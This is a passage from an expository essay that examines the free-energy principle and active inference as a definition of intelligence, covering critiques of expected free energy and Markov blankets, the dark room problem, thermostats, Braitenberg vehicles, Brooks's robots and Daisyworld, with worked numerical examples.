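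This second form explains much of the appeal of expected free energy, since it seems to produce curiosity without anyone having to add it. If the gardener doesn't mind whether the ground is wet or dry, G is 0.464 for the lawn and 0.693 for the awning. She then looks at the lawn, because she can learn something from it. In practice, active-inference agents often choose plans at random with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), so they are more likely to choose a plan with a lower G. Many versions also reward plans that would help the agent learn about fixed features of its environment, such as how often there is dew.

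### Preferences as predictions

In active inference, the preferred distribution g(o) takes the place of a reward. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) restates the standard view that preferred outcomes are prior beliefs. They are predictions that the agent acts to make true, like the setpoint of the temperature controller described earlier. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) justifies this by equating the value of a state with its log probability, on the grounds that the states a creature is usually in are characteristic of it. This fits body temperature and the fish in water, but it fits chronic pain less well, since a person can be in pain most of the time and still not want to be.

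McGregor and colleagues use the word "expectance" for something that could be either a prediction or an intention. The mathematics allows an agent to revise an expectance, act to fulfil it, or do some of each at once.

But a single model can't easily do both jobs. Da Costa and colleagues say that an agent may build an "optimism bias" into its model by treating preferred sensations as more likely. Suppose the gardener did this by lowering her estimate of how often it rains to 7% of nights, so that her model predicted dry ground 75% of the time. After seeing a wet lawn, she would put the chance of rain at 26%, compared with 65.9% under her original model, and her model error would rise from 0.318 to 0.666. An agent that puts its wishes into its model therefore deliberately increases the divergence that the proposed definition requires it to minimise.

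Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, find a related confusion in the notation. Papers often use the same symbol, P(o), for the observations an agent predicts and the observations it prefers, although the two usually differ. Champion and colleagues take four formulas for expected free energy from the literature and try to derive them all from one definition. They succeed only by assuming that the preferred distribution links states to observations in the same way as the model does, which limits what an agent can prefer. The gardener's model makes wet ground at least 20% likely whatever the weather, so she could not have a 90% preference for dry ground, because that would require a negative probability of rain. They add that nobody has yet justified this definition, and that the one they know to be justified yields only two of the four formulas.

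### Does expected free energy follow from variational free energy?

Even if the free-energy principle requires agents to minimise variational free energy, it is not obvious why they should also minimise G. The usual argument is a reductio, which starts from the premise that everything about an agent, including its choice of plans, changes to reduce free energy. An agent that expected to choose plans without regard to their free energy would therefore contradict the principle, so it must expect to choose plans that minimise future free energy.

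Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this argument doesn't establish which formula represents free energy in the future. They propose what they consider the natural candidate, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF). Written next to the expected free energy, it is

FEF = E[ ln q(s | o) − ln g(s, o) ]

G = E[ ln q(s | a) − ln g(s, o) ]

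where E is an average over the states and observations the agent predicts, and g(s, o) is a version of its model that is biased towards its preferences. The FEF uses the belief the agent would have after making the observation, as variational free energy does, while G uses its belief beforehand. The difference between them is the expected information gain:

G = FEF − expected information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in G comes from subtracting the information gain in its definition, not from extending variational free energy into the future. They also show that the FEF is an upper bound on the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences, so reducing it limits that surprisal. G is normally a lower bound (for the lawn, G is 0.509 and the expected surprisal is 0.738), so reducing it does not guarantee any limit on the surprisal.

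They go further and say that the FEF discourages exploration, because the information gain appears as a penalty when they split the FEF into accuracy and complexity. This depends on how the preferences enter the biased model. If g(s, o) is the preferred distribution of observations multiplied by the agent's posterior, which is how they define it for G, a more informative observation improves the accuracy by exactly as much as it adds to the complexity. A gardener with no preference between wet and dry then gets an FEF of 0.693 for both the lawn and the awning, so she is indifferent to information. Their main argument still holds, because minimising the FEF gives her no reason to seek information.

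They propose that an agent minimise the divergence from the future it predicts to the future it wants, which they call the free energy of the expected future. This requires an accurate model to make predictions and a separate biased copy to express preferences, which avoids the problem with optimism. If inference is exact, the free energy of the expected future reduces to the preference gap, without the ambiguity term. The gardener who prefers dry ground 75% of the time would then look at the lawn (a gap of 0.061) and not under the awning (0.288), because the lawn's 59% chance of dry ground is closer to 75% than the awning's certainty is. The choice experiments described earlier show the same oddity.

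Millidge and colleagues do not object to using G in practice. They think a fully Bayesian treatment of exploration would probably have to consider several steps at once, including how an agent will later use what it learns now.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply keeps variational free energy and changes the model. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) add "epistemic priors" to an agent's generative model alongside its preferences. These priors make a plan more probable if it keeps many states within reach, and a state more probable if the observations there are predictable. They also favour observations that would teach the agent about unknowns that stay fixed. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the agent's plans, plus a constant and a complexity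 penalty for changing its beliefs.

One test of the idea used a small T-shaped maze, with a reward in the left or right arm and a cue elsewhere showing which. In 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue first and always found the reward. Two agents without these priors never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time. Standard planning with G also scored 100%. In a maze where actions had random effects, the new method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 61% for standard planning. The new method could plan to react to whatever happened, while the standard method scores fixed sequences of actions.

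In a larger task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, the agent with epistemic priors succeeded 89% of the time. So did an agent that had no epistemic priors but corrected for the tendency to plan as if chance events would turn out well. The epistemic priors gave no advantage, probably because the agents came across the key and the door as they moved around.

The experiments show that epistemic priors can produce useful curiosity, but not that the free-energy principle requires them. An agent that wanted only the reward, but took into account what it would know later, would also visit the cue in the T-shaped maze. The theorem doesn't show this requirement either, because Nuijten and colleagues choose the epistemic priors so that G appears in the result. These priors also depend on the agent's current beliefs, whereas a prior is normally fixed before inference begins. Choosing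 the priors this way moves the information-seeking term from the objective into the model, where it still needs a justification.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) objects that epistemic priors build the drive for information into the agent's model of the world, and argues that desired outcomes should not be treated as prior knowledge. It instead makes information-seeking a constraint on planning that can switch off when the agent doesn't need it. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends epistemic priors to agents that are still learning their models, but adds that proper planning requires a further correction, because variational free energy otherwise rewards an agent for acting randomly.

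Friston and his collaborators defend expected free energy differently, by deriving it from physics. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), which appeared before the criticism, derives it as an upper bound on a surprisal. This doesn't contradict Millidge and colleagues, because the bound is on the surprisal of the agent's own future internal and active states, while their argument concerns the surprisal of its observations. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) reaches a similar formula by considering whole paths through time, and concludes that the most likely paths of certain systems look as if they maximise information gain while minimising cost. Both derivations apply only to systems that meet particular physical conditions. For example, the 2019 bound holds only if the system converges to a steady state, in which the probabilities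 of its states no longer change.

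## The claim that every persisting system minimises free energy

The physical conditions in those derivations are part of a claim about much more than planning. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, state it for any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state, meaning its overall pattern persists only because energy keeps flowing through it. They hold that we can describe such a thing as performing elementary Bayesian inference, so anything that exists gathers evidence for its own existence. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, give the example of convection cells, the rolling patterns in a heated fluid, and compare an organism's steady state to its phenotype.

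Most people who build models with free energy write down a generative model, including preferences, and program an agent to minimise free energy under it, like the maze agents described earlier. Da Costa (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, calls this a normative framework that refines a descriptive principle. The method can work whether or not the principle is true, because the designer programs the minimisation in. An agent's success in a maze is therefore no evidence that cells or stones minimise free energy, and the technical objections to the principle don't count against the method.

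### The derivation

The derivation starts with a system whose state z changes partly by a fixed rule and partly at random:

dz/dt = f(z) + noise

The claim assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, in which each state z has a fixed probability p(z). Millidge and colleagues say that the free energy principle takes this as an axiom and does not explain how a system reaches a steady state.

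Each state has a surprisal, −ln p(z), which we can picture as height in a landscape where probable states lie low. Under some further assumptions, f has two parts. One moves the system downhill towards more probable states, which offsets the noise that scatters it. The other, called the solenoidal flow, moves it around the slope at a constant height.

The next step divides the states into four groups. Internal states belong to the thing itself and external states to its surroundings. Sensory and active states lie in between, with the restriction that internal states don't directly influence sensory ones and external states don't directly influence active ones. For a cell, Friston and colleagues suggest that the sensory states are at the surface of the membrane and the active states are in the protein filaments beneath it.

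The sensory and active states together must form a Markov blanket, a term that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This means that once we know the blanket's state b, the internal states x tell us nothing more about the external states y:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and average external state. The derivation assumes that we can calculate the average external state from the average internal state, using a function called the synchronisation map. Each average internal state then corresponds to a probability distribution over external states, called the belief it encodes. If that belief is the one Bayes' rule would give, the inference gap is zero and free energy equals surprisal. The internal and active states tend to move towards lower surprisal, so we can also describe them as moving towards lower free energy.

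### Three rooms in a row

Suppose heat passes between neighbouring rooms in a row of three, while random draughts disturb each one. The temperatures of the first, middle and last rooms, measured as deviations from normal, are y, b and x:

dy/dt = −y + ½b + noise

db/dt = −b + ½y + ½x + noise

dx/dt = −x + ½b + noise

The last room is the thing, the first is its environment, and the middle is the blanket, which we won't divide into sensory and active parts for now. The noise is strong enough to give an isolated room a variance of 1. Since there is no solenoidal flow, this is strictly an equilibrium, the simplest kind of steady state.

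In the steady state, the temperatures of the outer rooms have a correlation of 1/3, so a warm last room suggests a warm first room. The middle room accounts for all of this correlation. Once we know its temperature, b, the outer temperatures are independent, each with a mean of b/2 and a variance of 1.

The synchronisation map is simple here because the two averages are equal. If the middle room is 2 degrees above normal, the last room is on average 1 degree above normal. We can read this as a belief that the first room is about 1 degree above normal, with a variance of 1. Someone who knew the steady state and looked at a thermometer in the middle room would reach the same belief by Bayes' rule. The last room therefore has an inference gap of zero, even though it only warms up and cools down.

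### Contact and independence

Early accounts of the principle assumed that if a system's inside and outside have no direct contact, whatever lies between them is a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside and outside are statistically independent given the blanket's state. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) shows that neither the lack of direct contact nor this independence implies the other, and that some papers had defined a blanket by one and some by the other.

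One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each variable drifts back towards zero, and each variable it depends on pushes it down when positive and up when negative. The internal and external variables never influence each other directly. But their figures imply that these two still have a correlation of 0.15 when the current values of both blanket variables (sensory and active) are known. This is because the blanket's earlier values affected both, and those earlier values can't be fully worked out from the current ones.

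Biehl and colleagues mainly dispute the free-energy lemma in a 2013 paper by Friston. The lemma states that a system's internal states encode some belief for which the internal and active states move as if they were reducing free energy. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that satisfy both definitions of a Markov blanket but for which no such belief exists.

Biehl and colleagues also find a gap in the argument that the belief must be correct. The 2013 paper argues that the divergence from the belief to the exact posterior has zero slope with respect to the internal and active states, so it must have reached its minimum of zero. But zero slope everywhere shows only that the divergence is constant with respect to those states. They give an example in which this constant can be arbitrarily large, so the internal states could encode a belief that is badly wrong about the outside.

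Friston and colleagues reply that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. They restrict the principle to blankets that arise when each state depends on only some of the others, and rule out solenoidal flow linking internal and active states to external and sensory ones. They admit that the early papers did not make the restriction explicit. On this view, the counterexamples lie outside the principle's scope. They find it unremarkable that the divergence can be large, and use the point to distinguish exact from approximate inference.

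Later versions also say that the belief is encoded by the most likely internal state given the blanket, rather than by the internal state itself. Biehl and colleagues consider this a different theory, to which their technical objections don't apply. But because the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, they question whether the internal states encode the belief.

The difference matters even for the three rooms. The inference gap is zero when we apply the synchronisation map to the last room's average temperature, which we calculate from the middle room, but it averages 0.5 nats when we use the last room's actual temperature. We would get a smaller average gap, 0.25 nats, by ignoring the last room's temperature and always attributing to that room the belief that the first room is near normal, with a variance of 1. Even the best possible rule based on the last room's actual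 temperature leaves a gap of 0.17 nats.

Another problem is that the restrictions Friston and colleagues add can rule out a synchronisation map. Under these restrictions, once the blanket is known, the external states depend statistically only on the sensory states, and the internal states only on the active ones. Suppose we replace the middle room with two rooms, a sensory one next to the first (external) room and an active one next to the last (internal) room. The external room's average deviation from its normal temperature is then half the sensory room's deviation, and the internal room's is half the active room's. If the active room is at its normal temperature, the internal room's average deviation is zero whether the sensory room is hot or cold. It therefore can't determine the external room's average deviation, so there is no synchronisation map.

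We could avoid this by letting the belief depend directly on the sensory state. But Biehl and colleagues point out that the lemma is then trivially true, because we can define the belief as the correct posterior.

### How many systems meet the conditions

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examine how often the assumptions hold in linear systems with weak coupling, the simplest systems to which the principle might apply. If the coupling is so weak that we can ignore its square, a lack of direct contact between the inside and outside produces a blanket. In a more precise calculation, the inside and outside become dependent because the same blanket states act on both. This dependence cancels only for particular combinations of coupling strengths, or in arrangements such as a one-way loop. With stronger coupling, even those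 arrangements generally don't produce a blanket unless all the influences are symmetric.

The strict version of the condition on solenoidal flow also requires symmetry between the groups. Heat exchange between rooms is symmetric, but most perception is not. For vision to meet the condition, sunlight would have to respond to an eye as strongly as the eye responds to sunlight. The revised version allows some asymmetry between external and sensory states, and between internal and active ones. Aguilera and colleagues say it is unclear how this version connects to minimising free energy, and that it has similar problems anyway. They conclude that systems that meet the conditions lack asymmetries we expect in living things.

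They also object that the derivation confuses the average rate of change with the rate at which the average changes. In the three-room example, when the middle room is 2 degrees above normal, the first room is on average 1 degree above normal. At that temperature it gains and loses heat at the same rate, so its average rate of change is zero. But if the middle room then cools, the first room's average temperature falls with it. The average is at the minimum of free energy, but free energy doesn't predict how that minimum will move.

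Friston and his collaborators have replied that the inference appears only on average, much as neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average. That claim could be true without explaining what any particular animal does, because that depends on the animal's history.

Two published comments defend the principle against the argument that suitable systems are rare. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) disputes the reading that physical systems in general must lack solenoidal coupling to their surroundings. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) argue that short-range interactions may keep solenoidal flow local enough for blankets to form in both linear and nonlinear systems. They leave it to future work to check whether realistic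 models meet this condition.

### Flames and moving boundaries

Raja and colleagues object that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the principle can't describe them. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape while the gas in it is constantly replaced, so no fixed set of particles forms its boundary. Raja and colleagues also describe a "Markov blanket trick", in which someone draws a boundary around a system after the fact and redescribes whatever the system does as inference.

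Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts that the first argument is valid but denies that interesting systems lack blankets. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that, as the number of variables in a sparsely coupled system grows, the probability of finding a blanket between two parts of it approaches 1. The proof uses a weaker kind of blanket, which lets some influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and it tends to zero as systems grow.

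The proof is a good answer to the complaint that blankets are rare, but it makes the principle less useful for identifying agents. If almost any division of a large system has an approximate blanket, having one doesn't distinguish a bacterium from an arbitrary volume of the water it swims in.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, deal with flames differently. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its environment, and lets the labels change over time. The boundary can therefore move through the material, as it does along a burning fuse. In simple simulations, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a fuse, a cell and a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls).

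They define a blanket over whole histories instead of single moments. If we know everything the blanket has done, we can treat it as a known force acting on two separate systems. This removes the dependence in Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, which came from the blanket's unobserved past. The approach works if each part of the blanket responds directly to only one side. The middle of the three rooms responds to both, so we can use a record of its temperature to infer something about the sum of its neighbours' temperatures, and learning one neighbour's temperature then helps us infer the other's. The three rooms therefore have a blanket at each moment but not over their history, and the reverse is true of the counterexample.

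Beck and Ramstead concede that blankets in the steady state are rare even when a system's dynamics have the right structure. They add that a blanket shows only that we can divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". If so, finding a blanket isn't enough to show that either part is inferring anything about the other.

### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, looked for blankets in a simulated chemical reaction that produces organism-like spots, which grow, divide, compete for a chemical they consume, and die. From 96,315 observations of spots, Pearson estimated how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside it, once various facts about the boundary are known. This measure is zero only if the inside and outside are independent given those facts.

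| What is known about the boundary | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flow of chemicals across it | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations at it | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flow strengthens the dependence between the concentrations on the two sides, because the flow reflects the difference between them. Once we know that difference, we can infer more about one side's concentration from the other's. Knowing the concentrations at the boundary reduces the dependence by only about a fifth.

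A thicker boundary separates a spot's inside from its surroundings much better. When Pearson took into account a band about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside became almost independent of what lay beyond the band. But empty patches of the chemical field showed the same independence with a band only two-thirds as wide. The independence therefore comes mainly from diffusion and doesn't show that a spot is an agent.

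Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, closely tracking a simple measure of how much a spot differed from the average spot. The reaction's equations include no calculation of a belief, so this rise and fall need not be a sign of inference.

The test shows that something can look like an organism without its visible boundary being a blanket. It doesn't rule out every kind of blanket for the spots, because it used only summaries of the inside and outside at a single moment. The simulated reaction also has no noise, whereas the derivation assumes some.

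### From a statistical tool to a physical boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for analysing a statistical model, and identifies which variables we can ignore once we know certain others. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be, or at least approximate, a real boundary between an organism and the world. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't establish that a Friston blanket exists. For example, a weather model might make tomorrow's rain independent of last week's once today's pressure is known, but that wouldn't make the pressure a physical boundary.

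Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that this confusion is a danger but think the distinction is a matter of degree. A researcher can start by using a blanket as a convenient tool and gradually add details of the actual boundary, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. Each addition makes the model a more specific claim about how the system works.

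This is a reasonable account of how a scientific model improves, although much of the improvement comes from the added biology. Seth and colleagues themselves say that a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, is best seen as *being* a model of its environment instead of *having* one. They think we are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions, a standard that a blanket alone doesn't meet.

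### Can evidence count against the principle?

According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the main criticism of the free-energy principle is that it is too general. If the principle can describe anything that persists, no observation of a persisting thing could refute it.

A common defence is that good physical principles often cannot be tested by themselves. Millidge and colleagues note that recent work draws close connections between the free-energy principle and the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the path of a thrown ball by requiring a quantity called the action to be stationary. A physicist has to specify the forces on the ball before least action predicts anything, and if the prediction fails, physicists usually conclude that the forces were wrong. Similarly, researchers can test a particular generative model of a brain without testing the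 free-energy principle.

Ramstead makes the related argument that the free-energy principle is equivalent to the constrained maximum-entropy principle, a standard method in physics for choosing the description that fits what is known and assumes the least beyond it. A free-energy model describes a system from the viewpoint of what is inside the blanket, while a maximum-entropy model describes it from the viewpoint of an outside observer. Raja and colleagues had suggested maximum entropy as an alternative to the free-energy principle, so Ramstead takes the equivalence as a point in the free-energy principle's favour.

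These comparisons defend the principle well as a modelling method, but they don't make it informative about intelligence. Least action is useful because the same simple description of the forces predicts many different paths. In the steady-state derivation, however, the generative model is the system's steady state, so we have to know how the system usually behaves before we can say what it believes. Maximum entropy applies even to a box of gas, so falling under such a principle doesn't make a system intelligent.

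The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the same complaint in *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020). He argues that free energy should apply to whole paths through time instead of single states, but adds that this would be equally true of unintelligent systems, and so would be "just a restatement of how physics works". He brings in goals to say something specific about intelligent systems.

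Pearson distinguishes a loose claim from a strict one. If "Markov blanket" means any boundary around something that persists and exchanges material with its surroundings, his spots trivially have one. If it means that the inside and outside are independent given particular boundary variables, the claim is testable, and it failed for the thin boundaries he tried. The principle can therefore be either very general or open to refutation, depending on how much someone commits to in advance.

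### A stone and a scientist

This creates a dilemma for anyone using the principle to define intelligence. Suppose first that the principle applies to everything that persists. The generative model is then the steady state, so observations occur exactly as often as it predicts, and the model error is zero. If we read beliefs from the average internal states, the inference gap is zero too. Friston and colleagues also treat the steady state as encoding the system's goals, which makes the preference gap zero in the long run. A stone, a scientist and the last of the three rooms would all score perfectly on all three divergences that the proposed definition might refer to.

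Suppose the principle holds only under the narrow conditions that Aguilera and colleagues describe. It would exclude the stone if the stone failed to meet them, but it might also exclude the scientist. Her eyes respond to the world much more than it responds to them. She also learns, so the probabilities of her internal states change over her lifetime. One could describe her as in a steady state over a short enough period, but that would leave out much of what makes her intelligent. Ramstead accepts that the steady-state version has limits, and says that organisms whose set points drift need additional structure. He adds that this version is only one of several. Versions based on paths avoid some of these restrictions, but they bring back the problem that the principle also applies to unintelligent things.

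Proponents answer that systems differ in the depth and reach of their models. Those Goertzel quotes distinguish "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference. An adaptive system's model extends into the future, and the system chooses between actions by comparing their expected free energy. The last room responds only to the heat that reaches it now, whereas a person in that room might close the blinds in the morning because she expects a hot afternoon.

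This distinction is sensible and probably captures something important about intelligence. But it doesn't come from the free energy principle, which describes both the room and the person as minimising free energy. The ranking depends on how far ahead a system's model extends and how many possible actions the system compares, and neither is a divergence between the model and the environment. Depth and divergence can even rank agents in opposite orders, as they might for the physicist and the person who studies only a clock.

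## Constructed cases where modelling and intelligence come apart

The proposed definition covers every agent, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Philosophers and engineers have imagined or built several candidates. Some match their surroundings almost perfectly but are plainly stupid, while others do something useful without any obvious model. Each case affects the three readings of the definition (model error, inference gap and preference gap) differently, and a defender can answer some cases better than others.

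### The dark room

An agent whose only goal was to predict its observations could move to a dark, silent room and stay there until it starved. Nothing would happen in the room to surprise it, so once it had learnt to expect darkness, its model error and inference gap would both be zero.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this case in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. Surprisal depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to its sensations. If these are just the frequencies of raw sensations, every agent should head for the nearest dark room. If an agent can assign any probabilities, the problem disappears, but the claim that agents reduce surprisal is compatible with anything they do.

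Friston replies that a dark room has low entropy but can still be surprising, because average surprisal also depends on the agent's model. An animal that expects light will be surprised by darkness and leave. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect caves.

To see how far this reply goes, suppose an animal's model says that it is light two-thirds of the time, which is true of its normal life. Average surprisal is entropy plus model error, so its options are as follows, in nats:

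| Where the animal lives | Entropy | Model error | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal surroundings | 0.637 | 0 | 0.637 |
| A dark room | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| A room where the light is always on | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| A dark room, after learning to expect darkness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a fixed model of single moments does best by finding the most likely observation and sticking to it. The animal should therefore leave the dark room, as Friston says, but then stay in a room where the light never goes off. Friston's account can avoid this, since he says that the models of real animals predict a changing sequence of sensations. An animal that expected night to follow day would find permanent light surprising too. The result in the last row is harder to avoid. If the animal can learn to expect darkness, the dark room is the best option, so Friston's reply works only if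 the animal has some expectations that experience doesn't revise.

Thornton illustrates his side of the dilemma with four robot cameras at a football match. All of them try to reduce surprisal, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another treats blobs as unremarkable and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select whichever robot had the lowest average free energy. But the robot that does nothing has very little surprisal, and nobody who wanted football footage would select it. The philosopher Clark objects that we can't say which robot is best until we specify a job and a period of time.

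### Food, light and company

The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) renewed the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, this time against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

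Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it doesn't linger in dark rooms. But they doubt that people make such predictions, and they argue that if we can attribute predictions freely, we can use them to explain any behaviour. For example, we could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

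Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that agents have optimistic predictions, some of them built into the body. An animal may keep expecting adequate blood glucose throughout a famine, which drives it to look for food. Experience and social life add other expectations. On this view, we can test the theory by specifying an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations and checking whether its behaviour follows.

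In their letter *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and two colleagues rely on curiosity instead. An agent that leaves the room may make more errors at first but fewer in the long run, because it learns about the world. They formalise this with expected free energy, and say that its information-seeking terms arise naturally from the mathematics. But a few weeks earlier, three of the four had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the curiosity comes from the definition, which subtracts the information gain. In the letter, the four also concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry.

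In their rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone equip the room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They doubt that anyone would stay in this "Homeostatic Room", even though it fulfils every bodily expectation. One could reply that people also have optimistic expectations, such as seeing friends and going hiking. But what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so Sun and Firestone conclude that this reply reintroduces the desires the theory was supposed to replace.

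They also point out that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask her friends to stop her. If predictions worked like desires, her prediction should make her drink more.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) simulates a case close to the Homeostatic Room. An active-inference agent lives on a grid of 25 squares, with a food source in each of two opposite corners. The sources are sometimes empty, and the agent can check one only by going there. Its only preference is not to run out of energy. When it nearly always chose the plan with the lowest expected free energy, it settled beside one source. When it chose more randomly, it explored more and died sooner. Across the reported settings, the entropy of the agent's location fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7 as its choices became less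 random. An even spread over the grid would give 3.2 nats.

Moreno-Bote helped develop a rival theory, in which agents try to keep many future paths open. An agent following that theory travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent that lived about as long. The active-inference agent's preference for survival was enough to get it to the food, but not to make it explore much. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such agents to explore more in environments where there is more to learn.

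The dark room is therefore a counterexample to the definition if divergence means model error or the inference gap. The replies work by giving the agent prior expectations of food, light and company, which function as preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) explains that minimum free energy means a fit between beliefs and environment for an agent without preferences, but a fit with what the agent values for an agent that has them. An agent that wants company has a large preference gap in an empty room, so it leaves. But a creature that preferred darkness would close its preference gap by staying, and the divergence gives no basis for calling one set of preferences more intelligent than another.

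Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between accuracy and optimism, citing a disputed finding that depressed people are more realistic but less motivated. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, go further and attribute the paradox mainly to the belief that agents should have accurate world models. Dropping that belief may resolve the paradox for active inference, but it also means giving up the most literal reading of the proposed definition.

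### Thermostats and simple vehicles

The computer scientist Richard Kennaway raised the earlier objection that a room thermostat regulates without modelling anything. It compares one reading with one setting and switches the heater on or off, without measuring the draught or the weather.

The internal model principle can't be used to answer him, because it covers only exact regulation. A defender could instead treat the setting as a prediction. Suppose the thermostat "predicts" that the room will be within a degree of 20°C 95% of the time. If the heater achieves this, the model error is zero. If a weaker heater manages only 60%, the error is 0.556 nats. On this reading, insulating the walls could improve the thermostat's model, which suggests that the error measures how well the heating system works rather than how much the thermostat knows.

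Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, explains why such a simple device can work for some tasks and fail at others. Correcting errors takes time, especially if the signal contains little information. His example is a parent who offers a fussy toddler one food after another and hears only "no". A similarly crude signal is enough for a thermostat because rooms cool slowly. Klein is criticising predictive processing, but his point also limits Kennaway's example, since an animal that waits for an error before reacting to a lion may die before it can correct it.

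In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines that are almost as simple but look much more purposeful. Two of them have a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side. In the first, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, so the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. In the second, the wires cross, so the wheel farther from the lamp turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeding up as it approaches. An onlooker might think the first fears the lamp and the second wants to attack it, although nothing in either represents a lamp.

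The wiring reflects the fact that light is brighter on the side nearer its source, but Braitenberg was the one who used this fact, and the vehicle has no beliefs to which Bayes' rule could apply. An observer can attribute beliefs to it, as with the doorstop, but the inference gap is then a property of that attribution. The later vehicles in the book have memories, and the thirteenth can predict, so Braitenberg himself added modelling as he tried to build richer minds.

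If a "model" must make predictions, thermostats and simple vehicles refute the slogan that every regulator needs a model. They don't refute the proposed definition of intelligence, because they make no predictions and aren't intelligent either. Refuting the definition this way would require an agent that is clearly intelligent but has no good model.

### Brooks's robots

Brooks thought his robots at MIT pointed towards such an agent. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he describes Herbert, which wandered around offices collecting drink cans. One part of Herbert looked for cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The parts coordinated through their effects on the world instead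 of sharing a description of it.

This is more impressive than what a thermostat does, because offices are untidy and people move around in them. Herbert's preference gap for collecting cans could be small even though Herbert had no map from which to calculate a model error. But its competence was narrow, and it could not fetch a can from a particular room on request. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that we could recover a model from the choices of an agent able to achieve a wide range of such goals.

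Toto, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, supports this reply. Maja Matarić wanted it to return to places it had visited, so she had it build a map of landmarks as it explored. The map was spread across many small behaviours instead of stored centrally, but it was still a map. Herbert and Toto suggest that an agent can do a good deal without a model but needs one to act on things it can't currently sense.

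### Daisyworld

Andrew Watson and James Lovelock introduced Daisyworld in 1983 to show that living things could stabilise a planet's temperature without planning to. Their imaginary planet has only black and white daisies, which both grow best at 22.5°C, and its sun gradually brightens. Black daisies absorb more sunlight and are therefore warmer than white ones, so they do better while the planet is cold. They warm the planet as they spread. White daisies then do better, and they cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

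With Watson and Lovelock's parameters, an 84% increase in sunlight would heat a bare planet from about 5°C to 51°C. If both kinds of daisy are present throughout, the temperature instead falls from about 26°C to 19°C.

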